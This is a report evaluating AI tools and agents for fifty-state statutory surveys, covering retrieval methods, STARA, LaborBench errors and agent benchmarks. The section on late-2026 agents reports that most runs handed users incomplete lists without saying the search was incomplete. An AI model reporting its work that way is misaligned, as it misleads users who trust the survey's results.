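StrucChunk, the system that Singh and colleagues built, adds context before the search. It keeps each section whole unless the section exceeds about 768 tokens, and it puts the name of the law, the chapter and the section number at the top of each chunk. It also appends 200-character summaries of up to three provisions that the section cites. For India's criminal procedure code, the share of questions with a relevant section in the top five results rose from 0.557 with ordinary chunks to 0.804. For the civil procedure code, it rose from 0.158 to 0.259.

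These gains probably overstate the benefit for surveys. Some of the questions cite a section by number, such as one about detention under "Section 167(2)(a)", and StrucChunk prints that number at the top of the matching chunk. Someone conducting a survey doesn't know the number in advance. On the civil procedure code, most of the improvement came from questions about cross-references, while the score for factual questions rose only from 0.102 to 0.114. The quality of the questions is also uncertain. The researchers wrote them with the help of AI and had a law graduate check 100 of the answers, but the paper gives the rate of agreement as "X/100", apparently a placeholder.

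Their test on Thai financial law is more informative, because other researchers wrote its 3,730 questions and it includes whole sections with nothing added. The table gives the share of questions for which the right section ranked in the top five.

| Chunks | All questions | Section cites other provisions | Section cites none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | 0.594 | 0.491 | 0.644 |
| Whole sections | 0.861 | 0.813 | 0.884 |
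| StrucChunk | 0.856 | 0.832 | 0.868 |

Whole sections did as well as StrucChunk overall, so the headings and summaries added nothing on average. Whole sections beat fixed-length chunks partly because the chunks held only 553 characters. For 30 percent of the questions, the right section was longer than that, so fixed-length chunks automatically failed under the scoring rules. They scored 0.845 on the remaining questions. Larger chunks might have closed much of the gap.

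Better search also does not guarantee better answers. Singh and colleagues cite results from the Thai benchmark in which using whole sections raised the F1 score of the final answers only from 0.722 to 0.739.

### Following cross-references

In the Thai results, adding cross-referenced text helped with some questions and hurt with others. StrucChunk's summaries raised the score by about 2 points when the right section cited other provisions, but its score fell by almost as much when the section cited none. Two-thirds of the questions were about sections without citations, so the net effect was slightly negative. Many of the other questions probably did not depend on the cited text, so the benchmark is a weak test of whether a system can use such text.

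Jalocha and Michelsen built a harder test from seven long Danish laws and seven long Polish ones. They looked for chunks that cite another provision and had a language model write questions that a reader could match to the chunk only by following the citation. They then discarded every question for which a keyword or embedding search ranked the right chunk in the top ten, and used a model to filter out questions that did not need the citation. This left 158 of 3,111 candidate questions in Danish and 300 of 4,299 in Polish. The researchers checked 28 questions in each language and judged 24 of the Danish and 22 of the Polish ones sound.

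Even here, five of the six faulty Polish questions came from list items whose lead-in ended in a colon. One item mentioned "the competent entity" to carry out medical examinations, and the question asked who that entity was. The question writer had overlooked the lead-in, which only required a minister to decide that.

The ordinary searches put none of the right chunks in the top ten, because the filter had removed every question they could answer. The researchers then had a large language model read each law in full and write a note on each chunk's context. With these notes, embedding search put the right chunk in the top ten for 55 percent of the Danish questions and 59 percent of the Polish ones, and keyword search did so for 39 and 47 percent.

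The quality of the notes mattered much more than the search method. When a smaller model wrote them, the embedding results fell to 40 percent in Danish and 42 percent in Polish. Replacing the embedding model with one the researchers expected to be weaker made almost no difference. In the failures they examined, the note often paraphrased the chunk, described the wrong topic, or gave the number of the cited section without explaining its contents.

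For 17 of the 22 sound Polish questions, the search also ranked at least one cited provision above the chunk that held the answer. A system that keeps only five results may therefore fill them with supporting text and drop the provision it needs. STARA avoids this problem because it evaluates each candidate provision separately.

Copying the cited text instead of summarizing it would prevent errors caused by poor notes, but the cited provision may be long and may cite others. Jalocha and Michelsen followed citations for only one step because models did not use longer chains reliably and the extra text often added noise. A survey system needs a similar limit, so a reviewer may have to follow the remaining citations by hand.

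A simpler method worked well on a smaller code. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting* (Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2026) describes an entry in a competition with 82 bar exam questions on the Japanese Civil Code. The basic system used BM25 keyword search to fetch ten articles, then pattern matching to add any article that those ten cited by number. This typically produced 11 to 17 articles per question.

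In the three versions they entered, the search found 94 to 98 percent of the relevant articles. The most elaborate version, which added embedding search and chose among the model's repeated answers by vote, answered 62 questions correctly, while the better of the two simpler versions answered 65. The three-question gap is too small to show that the additions hurt accuracy, but they did not visibly improve it.

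Recall would probably be lower on a large state code. The Japanese code has only 725 articles, so ten results cover more than 1 percent of it, and bar exam questions tend to use the code's own vocabulary. Adding the provisions that a statute cites by number takes little enough computation to do for all fifty states. But this would not connect a provision that uses the word "employer" to the section that defines it, because such provisions usually don't cite the definition by number. To make that connection, the system needs a list of defined terms and the scope of each one.

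## Finding every relevant provision

After a code is split into chunks, a survey system selects which ones a language model will read. The five top-ranked sections may be enough to answer one question about one state, but a system that returned only five correct entries from the earlier list of 1,469 federal crimes would have a recall of 0.3 percent.

### Fetching more results

The obvious remedy is a larger k. *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (Cengiz, 2026) measured its effect with 264 questions from the entrance exams for Polish legal trainees. Nearly every question has a single governing article, which the system had to find among 82,508. *Generative Chinese Statute Retrieval* (Tu, Su and colleagues, 2026) used questions from the public about Chinese law, with 55,348 candidate articles. Its best method was a model trained to write out the label of the right article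 directly. The table shows how often a correct article appeared among the first results.

| Search | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, keyword search (BM25) | 73.9% | 79.2% | 84.1% |
| Poland, search using notes on each article, then reordering by a model | 81.1% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| China, best method | 53.6% | 54.7% | not given |

Fetching twenty times as many results raised the better Polish system's score by about six points, but the system still missed one question in eight. The Polish questions were also easy to search for, because each names the act that governs it. The Chinese questions use everyday language, and fetching twenty results instead of five barely helped. Many systems have a model reorder the results of a first search, but Tu and colleagues point out that reordering cannot recover an article that the first search missed.

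Retrieving extra provisions can also make answers less accurate. When Cengiz gave a model random articles from the correct act and asked for the legal basis of each exam answer, it cited the right article 37.7 percent of the time, compared with 47.0 percent when it had no legal text. The plausible but irrelevant articles seem to have overridden what the model had learned in training. A search of one state's unemployment law could have a similar effect, since the fourth and fifth results will often be sections close to the right one.

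When a top-k search fails, the system usually returns a confident "no". One version of Hariri and Ho's system gave the model five sections and instructed it to pick the most relevant, or to answer "no" if none seemed relevant. The model found nothing relevant almost a fifth of the time, and in those cases the system caught only 12 percent of the true "yes" answers. A reader of the survey would see the same "no" whether a state had no provision or its provision ranked sixth and never reached the model.

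### How STARA searches

A language model uses the user's description of the task to draft a broad keyword filter, which typically cuts the code to several thousand candidate provisions. The user can edit, replace or switch off the filter. STARA then sends each candidate, its restored context and the rubric to a second model. Surani and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, in the 2025 paper, but they note that any sufficiently capable model would do.

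*Frequently Asked Questions* from Stanford RegLab, which built STARA, describes the system's method as "batch annotation followed by aggregation", in contrast to a single thread of research. The model judges each provision separately, so it reviews the thousandth match as thoroughly as the first. The final report also lists the rejected candidates, with the reasons for rejecting them. A reader who doubts a negative result can look up the provision there and see whether the model misread it or never received it.

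One drawback of STARA is that it does not merge duplicates, so a commission that appears in four sections can produce four entries. An early version of the paper reported 2,305 federal crimes, but the authors lowered the figure to 1,983 after finding an error in how they had removed duplicates.

The second drawback is that more reading creates more chances for a wrong "yes". Suppose a model finds 90 percent of relevant chunks and wrongly accepts 2 percent of the others. The precision of its list depends heavily on how common the relevant chunks are:

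| Relevant chunks among 10,000 | Correct entries | Wrong entries | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 190 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 45 | 199 | 0.18 |

A survey of reports to Congress resembles the first row, because such reports are common in the US Code. A question answered by one section per state is closer to the second row, or worse. Filtering out chunks before the model reads them saves money and also prevents the model from misjudging them.

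### Keyword filters and what they miss

STARA's filters are regular expressions, so the pattern `tax` passes any provision that contains that string, and `.*` passes everything. Surani and colleagues found that some broad filters greatly reduced computing costs without reducing recall, though they give no figures.

For LaborBench, Afane and colleagues divided 40 types of question into eight batches of five and wrote one filter for each batch. Every filter has two parts. Here is a shortened version of the one that covers voluntary contributions and nonprofit employers, among other subjects:

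```
(?=.*(unemployment|employ|benefit|tax|...))
(?=.*(voluntary.*contribut|reduce.*rate|nonprofit|religious|...))
```

Each line is a lookahead, a test that succeeds if any term in the list occurs somewhere in the text. A provision must pass both tests. The first matches general unemployment insurance vocabulary, which appears in nearly every provision in that part of a code, so the second does most of the filtering. Within a term, `.*` allows any words in between, so `reduce.*rate` matches "reduce its contribution rate".

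Suppose a state's law reads, "An employer may voluntarily pay an additional amount to lower its tax rate." This describes a voluntary contribution, but it fails the second test. "Voluntarily" does not contain the string "voluntary", the sentence does not use "contribution", and the filter includes "reduce" but not "lower". The model would not see the sentence, so the survey would record a "no".

In practice, the filter might still keep the provision because of other words in the same section. The five questions in a batch share a filter, and this one also passes any text in which a number comes before the word "day". A section that gives employers 30 days to pay would pass for that reason alone, even if the deadline has nothing to do with the question.

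Afane and colleagues reported 69 cases in which STARA missed a provision in the DOL compilation. Two questions accounted for 24 of them: whether a state accepts a search for part-time work, and whether it covers more nonprofit organizations than federal law requires. Federal law requires coverage only of nonprofits with at least four workers in each of 20 weeks. The other 38 questions averaged about one miss each. States that extend nonprofit coverage word their provisions in many different ways, and the researchers concluded that the filters had sometimes removed the relevant provisions before they reached the model.

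The filters probably don't explain all 24. Some states accept part-time searches only under regulations or agency policy, which STARA did not search, so no change to the filter would have found them. The nonprofit filter is also quite loose. It passes any provision that contains "religious", "charitable" or "educational", or a number followed by "week". The model may therefore have received some of the missing provisions and misread them. Rerunning the two questions without a filter would separate these causes, but Afane and colleagues do not report doing this.

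Users can test a filter in two ways. The first is to collect provisions known to qualify, preferably from states with different drafting habits, and confirm that all of them pass. The second is to have the model read a random sample of the rejected provisions, which can expose a bad filter but cannot prove that a filter is good. If the filter rejects 40,000 provisions and a sample of 300 contains no matches, as many as 1 percent of the rejected provisions could still qualify, which would be 400 missed provisions.

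### Filtering by meaning

Surani and colleagues tried replacing keyword search with embedding search, which can match "lower" with "reduce". They found that it retrieved some of the relevant provisions but struggled with "the long tail", which can contain thousands of provisions in a large survey. They do not report how many it missed.

Embedding search likely struggles to find every relevant provision because it ranks results and needs a cutoff. A typical criminal statute, which says that whoever does something shall be fined or imprisoned, will rank near the top for a query about crimes. But a provision that makes it an offense to violate an earlier section may share little more than a word or two with the query, so it ranks far down among thousands of provisions about inspections, licenses and civil fines. A cutoff low enough to include it also lets in most of the irrelevant text, so the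 ranking saves very little reading.

Keyword filters lose provisions too, but a person can read the filter and predict what it will reject. It is much harder to tell from an embedding why one provision ranked 800th and another 8,000th. The two methods could also be combined, so that a provision goes to the model if it passes either one. Surani and colleagues suggest designing semantic search specifically for statutes, and point out that running STARA on the whole code avoids the problem but costs more.

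### Three surveys of single codes

Surani and colleagues tested STARA on three subjects for which people had already compiled lists. The House Clerk publishes a list of reports that agencies owe to Congress. Researchers at the Heritage Foundation and the Mercatus Center compiled a list of federal crimes in 2019 by searching the US Code for stock phrases. The list of San Francisco's commissions came from the City Attorney. In the table, the first two rows count sections of the US Code and the third counts city bodies.

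| Survey | On the existing list | New | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to Congress | 1,449 | 5,365 | 0.96 | 0.995 |
| Federal crimes | 1,469 | 514 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The researchers measured recall as the share of each existing list that STARA found. They then reviewed every apparent miss, fewer than 150 in all, and dropped those that did not belong on the list, such as typographical errors. This correction is reasonable, but it can only raise the recall score.

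A larger uncertainty is what both STARA and the earlier lists missed. The researchers acknowledge that STARA's keyword filters resemble the methods people used to make the lists. Both could miss a crime defined in unusual wording, and that omission would not lower STARA's measured recall. The near-perfect scores therefore show that STARA can replace the earlier searches, but they are weaker evidence that it found every relevant crime.

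As with the crimes, the precision for reports to Congress is uncertain because the sample was only 50. Between about 75 and 900 of the 6,814 sections could plausibly be wrong. Even if all the errors were among the new entries, more than 4,000 of them would still be correct.

However, some of the new entries may be for duties that are no longer in effect. The Clerk lists reporting duties in effect during a particular Congress, whereas the US Code also retains one-time duties whose deadlines have passed, such as the reorganization plan in section 9682 of Title 22, which was due in February 2019. The paper does not report how many of the 5,365 new sections are of this kind, so the figure is not a count of reports that the Clerk overlooked.

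The commissions survey was hard for its size because San Francisco's law mentions boards, committees and working groups thousands of times, and the model had to distinguish the provisions that create such a body from those that only refer to one. The search also covered 15,833 city resolutions, because a resolution can establish a commission without any entry in the municipal code.

A list of this kind can be a starting point for other research. Surani and colleagues used their list to test whether agencies comply with a 2022 law that requires them to publish certain reports to Congress. STARA identified 1,119 reports that the law covers. The government's online repository had 42 of them, and the Congressional Record mentioned 98. The researchers then searched elsewhere online for a random sample of 55 of the remaining reports and found 12. It is unclear whether the others exist.

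### AI research tools in early 2025

Surani and colleagues also gave the federal crimes task to three commercial products: OpenAI's Deep Research, Google's Deep Research and Westlaw's AI survey tool. The two Deep Research tools search the web on their own and write a report, while Westlaw's tool draws on a legal database. Because results varied from run to run, the researchers tried each product three times and kept the run with the highest recall.

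| System | Recall | Precision | Provisions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARA | 0.998 | 0.98 | 1,983 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.144 | 0.89 | 282 |
| Westlaw AI Jurisdictional Surveys | 0.072 | 0.415 | 113 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.044 | 0.881 | 84 |

STARA found about seven times as many provisions as the next-best system. The paper's text puts this at 17 times, but its own figures and a later statement by Stanford RegLab support seven. Westlaw's tool cited 121 provisions that do not exist, which, according to Stanford RegLab, was more than half of what it returned.

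The precision scores favor the commercial tools, because the researchers counted an entry as correct without checking it if STARA or the 2019 list also included it. But the test also put these tools at a disadvantage, because STARA had the full text of the US Code, while the two Deep Research tools had to find the law on the web. The researchers also told those tools not to consult the 2019 list or a similar one by an association of defense lawyers, although a sensible human researcher would start with these lists. OpenAI's tool sometimes used them anyway, and the researchers discarded those runs.

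Still, web access doesn't explain why a tool would stop at 84 crimes, since the US Code is free online. The products seem to have stopped once they had enough sources for a report. These figures describe tools from early 2025, and the underlying models have improved greatly since then.

### Agents in late 2026

Newer systems work as agents. The model plans its own search, writes and runs code, and can hand parts of the job to other models. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tested three such agents on exhaustive search. Each received a folder of documents and had to return every one that met a condition, typically about 5 percent of the total. None of the ten collections contains statutes, but three are legal. The targets in those three were passages from court opinions that cite one of four particular cases, court opinions that wrongly summarize a cited case, and contract clauses of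 a given type.

For comparison, the researchers had a much cheaper model, GPT-6-Luna, read every document, 20 at a time. The table gives averages over the ten tasks, except for the costs, which are totals for all ten, each with half of its collection.

| System | Recall | Precision | Tokens used per token in the collection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.628 | 0.649 | 0.06 | $36 |
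| GPT-6-Astra | 0.696 | 0.650 | 0.08 | $173 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.819 | 0.609 | 2.56 | $317 |
| GPT-6-Luna, reading everything | 0.808 | 0.435 | 1.61 | $29 |

These recall scores are far above those of the 2025 tools, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The two GPT agents still missed about a third of the answers. The agents' main difficulty was that they left most of a large collection unread. All three judged documents well when they had only 100, half of them relevant, scoring above 0.92 on F1.

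In one task, agents had to find every statement that contradicted the passage paired with it, in a collection of 290,956 pairs. GPT-6.1-Sol printed 295 pairs, wrote rules based on cues such as negation and dates, and ran the rules over the rest. It found 18 percent of the contradictions. The rules acted as a keyword filter and failed in the same way as the filters for unemployment law, by rejecting answers that used other words. The GPT agents' average recall fell from 80 and 84 percent on collections a tenth of the full size to 48 and 53 percent on the full collections.

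Claude Opus 5.5 usually divided the documents among dozens of copies of a smaller model, which read them in parallel. This raised recall to 80 percent on the contradictions task, but the agent made a mistake in combining the results. It looked at 30 of the 5,161 pairs that the smaller models had marked "uncertain", then included them all, and only 55 percent of its final list was correct. On the court passages, it relied on keyword rules, and most of the passages it missed were never read by a model.

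The agents' final messages may be a bigger concern than their recall for someone ordering a survey, because a user who gets a list with no warning has little reason to suspect that a third of the relevant provisions are missing. In 184 of 200 runs, the GPT agents' messages did not mention that the search was incomplete. Claude Opus 5.5's messages mentioned it in 72 of 100 runs and acknowledged some limitation in 27 others.

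Agents that run follow-up searches do not reliably find what the first search missed, either. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), which tests how well systems find scientific papers, the first 100 results of an ordinary search contained 70 percent of the target papers, and agents that searched further found almost none of the rest.

The cheap model's result is the most useful for statutory surveys because, by reading everything, it nearly matched the best agent's recall at less than a tenth of the cost. The ten half-size collections total about 76 million tokens, so the model cost roughly 40 cents per million. At that rate, one pass through the statutes of all fifty states, some 650 million tokens, would cost about $250. Including definitions and lead-ins would add to this, but cost is no longer a strong reason to filter by keyword.

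Precision is the harder problem. The state statutes have 1.8 million sections, and a model that wrongly accepted 1 percent of them would produce 18,000 false entries. Limiting the search to each state's unemployment law would remove most of these but could miss relevant provisions elsewhere in the code. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having a stronger model recheck whatever the cheaper one accepts, which would cost much less than having the stronger model read everything. Because the stronger model would never see what the first rejected, the first should accept doubtful cases.

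### Computing time

Exhaustive search takes longer than the "minutes" that commercial vendors advertise. STARA needed about 20 minutes to filter one state's provisions and answer a batch of five questions. The rest follows by multiplication:

| Job | Time |
|---|---|
| 5 questions, one state | 20 minutes |
| 5 questions, fifty states | 16.7 hours |
| 40 questions in eight batches, fifty states | 133 hours |
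| The same, with four tasks running at once | 33 hours |

Afane and colleagues estimate that answering one question for fifty states takes 3.3 hours, or 50 minutes with four tasks running at once. Each figure is one-fifth of the time for a batch of five questions. A question run alone could take longer if the system normally reads each provision once for all five.

The tasks are independent, so more computers would shorten the wait without adding much to the total cost. With fifty tasks running at once, one for each state, the eight batches would take 2 hours and 40 minutes. The San Francisco survey ran on two graphics processors that together rented for $2.58 an hour. At that price, 133 hours would cost about $340.

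These times assume that the filters are on. If a filter passes a quarter of the provisions, switching it off makes the model read four times as many, and the 33 hours could become more than five days. It may make sense to filter for most questions and keep unfiltered search for topics on which statutory wording varies most between states, such as part-time work and nonprofit coverage.

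## Deciding what a provision says

A system can find the right section of a code and still give the wrong answer. In the random sample of 30 outputs that Hariri and Ho checked by hand, search put the right section among the top five 93 percent of the time, but the models cited the right one only 73 percent of the time. The outputs came from three models from 2024: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. When the citation was right, the answer was right 79 percent of the time. In round numbers:

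| Result | Outputs |
|---|---|
| Checked by hand | 30 |
| Right section among the top five | 28 |
| Right section cited | 22 |
| Right section cited and right answer given | about 17 |

The last count is approximate because no whole number out of 22 comes to 79 percent. Hariri and Ho may have swapped two figures. Seventeen out of 22 is 77 percent, which they report as the accuracy when the right section was in the top five, and 22 of those 28 outputs had the right citation, which is 79 percent.

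Search failed only twice, but about 11 of the other 28 outputs had the wrong citation, the wrong answer or both. Some of those 11 may still have had the right answer, because the models sometimes answered correctly while citing the wrong section. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in newer models, which often answer questions about Chinese, Californian and German law correctly but cite the wrong law.

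With only 30 outputs, the true rate of correct citations could plausibly be between 56 and 86 percent, and the rate of correct answers after a correct citation between 57 and 90 percent. The sample also mixes three models and is too small to show which kinds of provision they misread.

The mistakes that Afane and colleagues documented on LaborBench are more useful for that purpose, because the paper explains the statute alongside many of the wrong answers. Most of the mistakes come from the survey tools of Westlaw and LexisNexis (Lexis+ AI), and a few come from STARA. The researchers chose many of these examples as illustrations, so the examples show what kinds of error occur but not how common each kind is.

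### Similar rules for different workers

One LaborBench question is whether a state has an alternative base period, which helps workers whose wages are too recent to count in the regular one. Some states also have an extended base period, which helps people who were injured or ill by counting wages from before they stopped working. For a claim filed in May 2026, the periods would be:

| Base period | Wages counted |
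|---|---|
| Regular | January to December 2025 |
| Alternative, in its most common form | April 2025 to March 2026 |
| Extended, as in Kentucky | Quarters of 2024, in place of quarters of 2025 |

A survey that confuses the alternative period with the extended one would mislead people who qualify with only one of them. A person who started a first job in November 2025 might qualify only with the alternative period, while someone who worked through 2024 and spent 2025 recovering from a work injury might qualify only with the extended one.

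Westlaw's tool counted Kentucky's extended base period as an alternative base period, although its answer used the term "extended base period". Section 341.090, as published on FindLaw, substitutes this period for workers who lack wages "because of a job-related injury" and who received workers' compensation or were eligible for it. A Kentucky Supreme Court opinion, also on FindLaw, explains that the extended period includes the four quarters before the regular base period. The term also appears in the section's title, as listed in the Kentucky Legislature's *Kentucky Revised Statutes*. Comparing the term in the question with the term in the statute would have exposed the error.

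That comparison would not work in Texas. Public.Law's *Tex. Labor Code Section 201.011* has a separate base period for people who could not work for most of a quarter because of "a medically verifiable injury or illness", but does not name it. Westlaw's tool and Lexis+ AI both called it an alternative base period, and Afane and colleagues marked them wrong because only people who were injured or ill can use it. However, the Texas legislator Turner also used this label in *H.B. No. 2128*, which puts a rule for illness and injury under the heading "alternative base periods". The tools' answers are wrong only under the benchmark's narrower definition, so the question has to include that definition.

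Tennessee has a rule that uses the same quarters as the common alternative base period but for a different purpose. Under section 50-7-218, a worker's base period becomes the last four completed quarters if the oldest of the last five already counted toward the worker's previous benefit year. This stops a worker from using the same wages twice. It does not help workers whose regular wages are too low, but Lexis+ AI presented it as if it did.

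The rubric can catch all three errors by having the model first record who may use the period and which quarters it covers, and then answer. The answer is "yes" only if the period is open to workers in general when their regular wages fall short. It is "no" for Kentucky and Texas, which require an injury or illness, and for Tennessee, which requires an overlap with an earlier claim.

### Qualifying for benefits and calculating them

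Wages determine both whether a worker qualifies for benefits and how much the worker receives, and the two rules often use similar words. One LaborBench question is whether a state calculates the weekly benefit from wages in several quarters. For Iowa, Westlaw's tool answered "yes" and cited section 96.4(4)(a), but that rule determines who qualifies. It requires total base-period wages of at least 1.25 times the wages in the highest quarter. The tool's answer described the rule as a method for "calculating eligibility", so a reader could spot the mistake without opening the statute.

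In New Hampshire, workers need earnings in at least two quarters to qualify for benefits. Lexis+ AI incorrectly concluded from this rule that the benefit formula combines quarters. The formula divides annual earnings by 26, which the benchmark classifies as a separate method.

Lexis+ AI made a different mistake with Wisconsin, which pays 4 percent of a worker's wages in the highest quarter of the base period. Lexis+ AI described this formula correctly but wrongly concluded that it "incorporates multiple quarters", perhaps because the base period contains four. The state compares all four quarters to find the highest, then calculates the amount from that quarter alone.

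A worked example exposes this type of error. Suppose a worker earned $8,000 in the best quarter and $4,000 in the second best, and ignore any minimum or maximum benefit. If wages in the second-best quarter rise to $6,000, the benefits change as follows:

| Formula | Second-best quarter $4,000 | Second-best quarter $6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin: 4% of the best quarter | $320 | $320 |
| Washington: 3.85% of the average of the two best quarters | $231 | about $270 |

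Only Washington's benefit depends on more than one quarter. The Iowa section fails the test sooner because it produces no dollar amount. If a model cannot calculate a benefit from the provision it cites, that provision is probably not the benefit formula.

### Exceptions that cover only part of a rule

LaborBench asks whether Utah waives recovery of an overpayment that an agency caused by mistake. Afane and colleagues quote section 35A-3-603 of the Utah Code, which prevents the state from recovering attorney fees and court costs after an "administrative error by the department". Another subsection requires repayment of the overpayment itself regardless of fault, but a quick reader could mistake the limit on fees and costs for a waiver. If the department overpaid someone by $2,000 and then spent $600 on a lawsuit to get it back, the person would still owe the $2,000 plus interest but not the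 $600.

The section also refers criminal cases to the law on "public assistance fraud", which suggests that it governs welfare payments and not unemployment insurance. If so, it doesn't support any answer to the question, which would depend on the repayment rule in Utah's unemployment law. The human reviewers may have missed this because the section uses the same terms as unemployment law, such as overpayment, fault and agency error. A rubric should therefore cover which program a provision governs as well as what it does.

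The opposite problem occurs when a statute limits a rule without stating an exception. Colorado reduces a worker's unemployment benefits by the amount of certain pensions, and one LaborBench question is whether the state excludes pensions unconnected to the worker's base-period job. The passage that Afane and colleagues cite has no sentence exempting them, but section 8-73-110(3) reduces benefits only for pensions "contributed to by a base period employer", so a pension from an earlier employer has no effect. The correct answer is "yes", and a model that searches only for the word "except" would miss it.

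For both types of provision, the model can apply the rule to a specific person and give the result in dollars. In Utah, the person still owes the full $2,000, and in Colorado, a $100 weekly pension from an old employer reduces the benefit by $0. These results are harder to misread than a general statement that the state "provides a waiver" or "deducts pensions".

### Powers that an agency may not have used

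STARA wrongly classified the Wyoming commission's power to choose another base period as an alternative base period. The commission could use that power to replace the regular period for everybody, which would still leave a worker whose wages fell short without a second chance to qualify. The Texas commission has a similar power to prescribe which four consecutive quarters of the last five form the regular base period, and that power alone doesn't create an alternative either.

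The model's reasoning can expose this error if the rubric requires the model to separate what the statute does from what it allows an agency to do. When the answer depends on an agency's decision, someone has to check whether the agency has issued a regulation. If Wyoming's commission has issued one that helps workers with insufficient wages, the answer should be "yes", with the regulation as the source.

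### Cooperation without authority to deduct

Food stamp agencies sometimes pay a household more than it is entitled to. Federal law lets states recover the excess by deducting it from unemployment benefits, and one question in LaborBench is which states have a statute that authorizes the deduction. STARA's answer for Michigan was "yes" because section 421.11 lets the unemployment agency share information with the US Department of Agriculture for the food stamp program. Sharing information could help an agency find people who owe money, but it doesn't authorize the agency to deduct the money from their benefits.

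Westlaw's tool made a more elaborate mistake in Alaska. It cited four provisions and concluded that together they supported a deduction. None of them combines the two things that the question requires, as Alabama's statute does:

| Provision | Takes money from unemployment benefits | Recovers a food stamp debt |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama: deduction of food stamp overpayments | Yes | Yes |
| Alaska: deduction of child support | Yes | No |
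| Alaska: recovery of unemployment overpayments | Yes | No |
| Alaska: collection rules of the food stamp program | No | Yes |
| Alaska: arrangements with other states on unemployment benefits | No | No |
| Michigan: sharing of data with the food stamp program | No | No |

The Alaska answer is persuasive because it cites four real provisions, each closely related to the subject, and a reviewer who confirms that they exist might accept it. Filling in a table like this one exposes the gap, provided that a "yes" requires one provision that meets both conditions, or several that expressly refer to one another. The verb also matters, since Alabama's statute requires an official to "deduct and withhold" the money, while Michigan's only allows agencies to exchange information.

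### Details that are not in the statute

The tools in the examples above misread real text, but for Tennessee, Westlaw's tool supplied text of its own. It cited section 50-7-403 as saying that employers can make voluntary contributions to lower their tax rate, that they must pay within 120 days of the start of the rate year, and that the state will not refund the money unless there was an error. According to Afane and colleagues, that section contains none of these rules. It explains how to calculate an employer's reserve ratio, which is the taxes the employer has paid minus the benefits charged to it, divided by its average taxable payroll.

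The 120 days may come from the Federal Unemployment Tax Act, which lets states count voluntary contributions toward a lower rate if employers pay them within 120 days of the start of the rate year. The tool may have applied this limit to a state that has no voluntary contribution program. Such an error is hard to spot by judgment alone because the detail is plausible and would be correct for some states.

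Invented text is easy to detect by computer. A program can extract every number, date and quotation from an answer and search for each in the cited section, allowing for numbers written as words. In the Tennessee case, it would have found neither "120" nor "one hundred twenty". The same check would miss the errors in the Kentucky, Iowa and Alaska answers because they do not depend on invented text.

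Some answers are more tentative but no better supported. Westlaw's answer for Alaska included the inference that the state's reductions from its standard tax rate "indicates that employers may take actions, such as voluntary contributions". The cited sections base the reductions on an employer's record and do not mention voluntary payments. Afane and colleagues found similar reasoning for Hawaii, Illinois and Maryland. Words such as "indicates", "suggests" and "implies" are worth flagging in a model's reasoning, since a provision that authorizes something usually does so directly.

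### How well newer models read the law they are given

These mistakes come from particular products and may not reflect what current models can do. Three tests from 2026 give a better idea because the researchers supplied the relevant law, so the mistakes could not come from a failed search.

The competition on the Japanese Civil Code that Alshehri and colleagues entered had a second part, in which the organizers supplied the relevant articles. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) used SARA, a set of US tax problems. According to *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025), SARA has 376 cases and nine sections of the tax code, which its creators edited to be self-contained and unambiguous. *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on bankruptcy exemptions, the rules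 on what property people can keep from their creditors.

| Task | Best result |
|---|---|
| Japanese Civil Code, yes or no | 96% correct, by a vote among several models |
| US tax, yes or no | 95% correct |
| US tax, exact amount owed | 82% correct |
| Bankruptcy exemptions, five basic tasks | F1 of 0.92 to 0.96 (0.91 on one task) |
| Bankruptcy exemptions, five advanced tasks | F1 of 0.50 to 0.63 |

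**The choice of model matters a great deal.** For the part of the competition that required a search, Alshehri and colleagues later kept the articles they had found and changed only the model and its instructions. Correct answers rose from 65 to 75 out of 82. Both models date from before mid-July 2025, so a newer one might do better still. A survey team can also save the retrieved provisions and have a better model read them again without repeating the search.

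Having several models vote on the answer also improved accuracy. On 258 practice questions, the best single model got 85 percent right and the best combination got 93 percent. Models from different developers disagreed more often than differently prompted versions of models from the same family, which made their votes more useful. But irrelevant text reduced the benefit. Nine versions voting together got 77 of 82 questions right when they received only the relevant articles, and 71 right when they received the search results, which included irrelevant ones.

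The winning system's three remaining errors resemble the ones in unemployment law. In two, most models misread a conditional exception that begins with "provided that". In the third, all nine models missed the difference between "all" and "any" and gave the same wrong answer, so agreement among models is useful evidence but not proof. The models' instructions also said that about half of the correct answers were "yes", which nobody running a new survey would know.

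**High scores can partly reflect memorization.** SARA has been public since 2020, and Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested whether models could pick out its original wording from close paraphrases. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest yes-or-no score, identified it about 90 percent of the time after an adjustment for guessing. The researchers then changed the numbers in the tax rules and in the facts of each case, so that remembered answers would be wrong.

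| Model | Yes or no: original | Yes or no: altered | Exact amount: original | Exact amount: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 75% | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 73% | 80% | 74% |

The yes-or-no columns cover only questions that need arithmetic. Kordjamshidi and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence of memorization, but the altered questions may also have been harder, because their false statements were within about 5 percent of the correct tax. The drop was much smaller for the exact amounts, which are a fairer comparison. These models could apply rules they had not seen before, though less reliably than the original scores suggest.

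Software could largely correct the models' weakness in calculation. When the models translated only the facts into a formal language and a program applied the rules, GPT-4o's score on exact amounts rose from 10 to 82 percent and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 81 to 88 percent. On questions without arithmetic, such as whether someone is a dependent, the models did better by reading the law directly. The method depends on people having already written the tax rules as code, and doing that for fifty states would be a huge job. A survey can use a simpler version, in which the model extracts the figures from a benefit formula and a program does the arithmetic.

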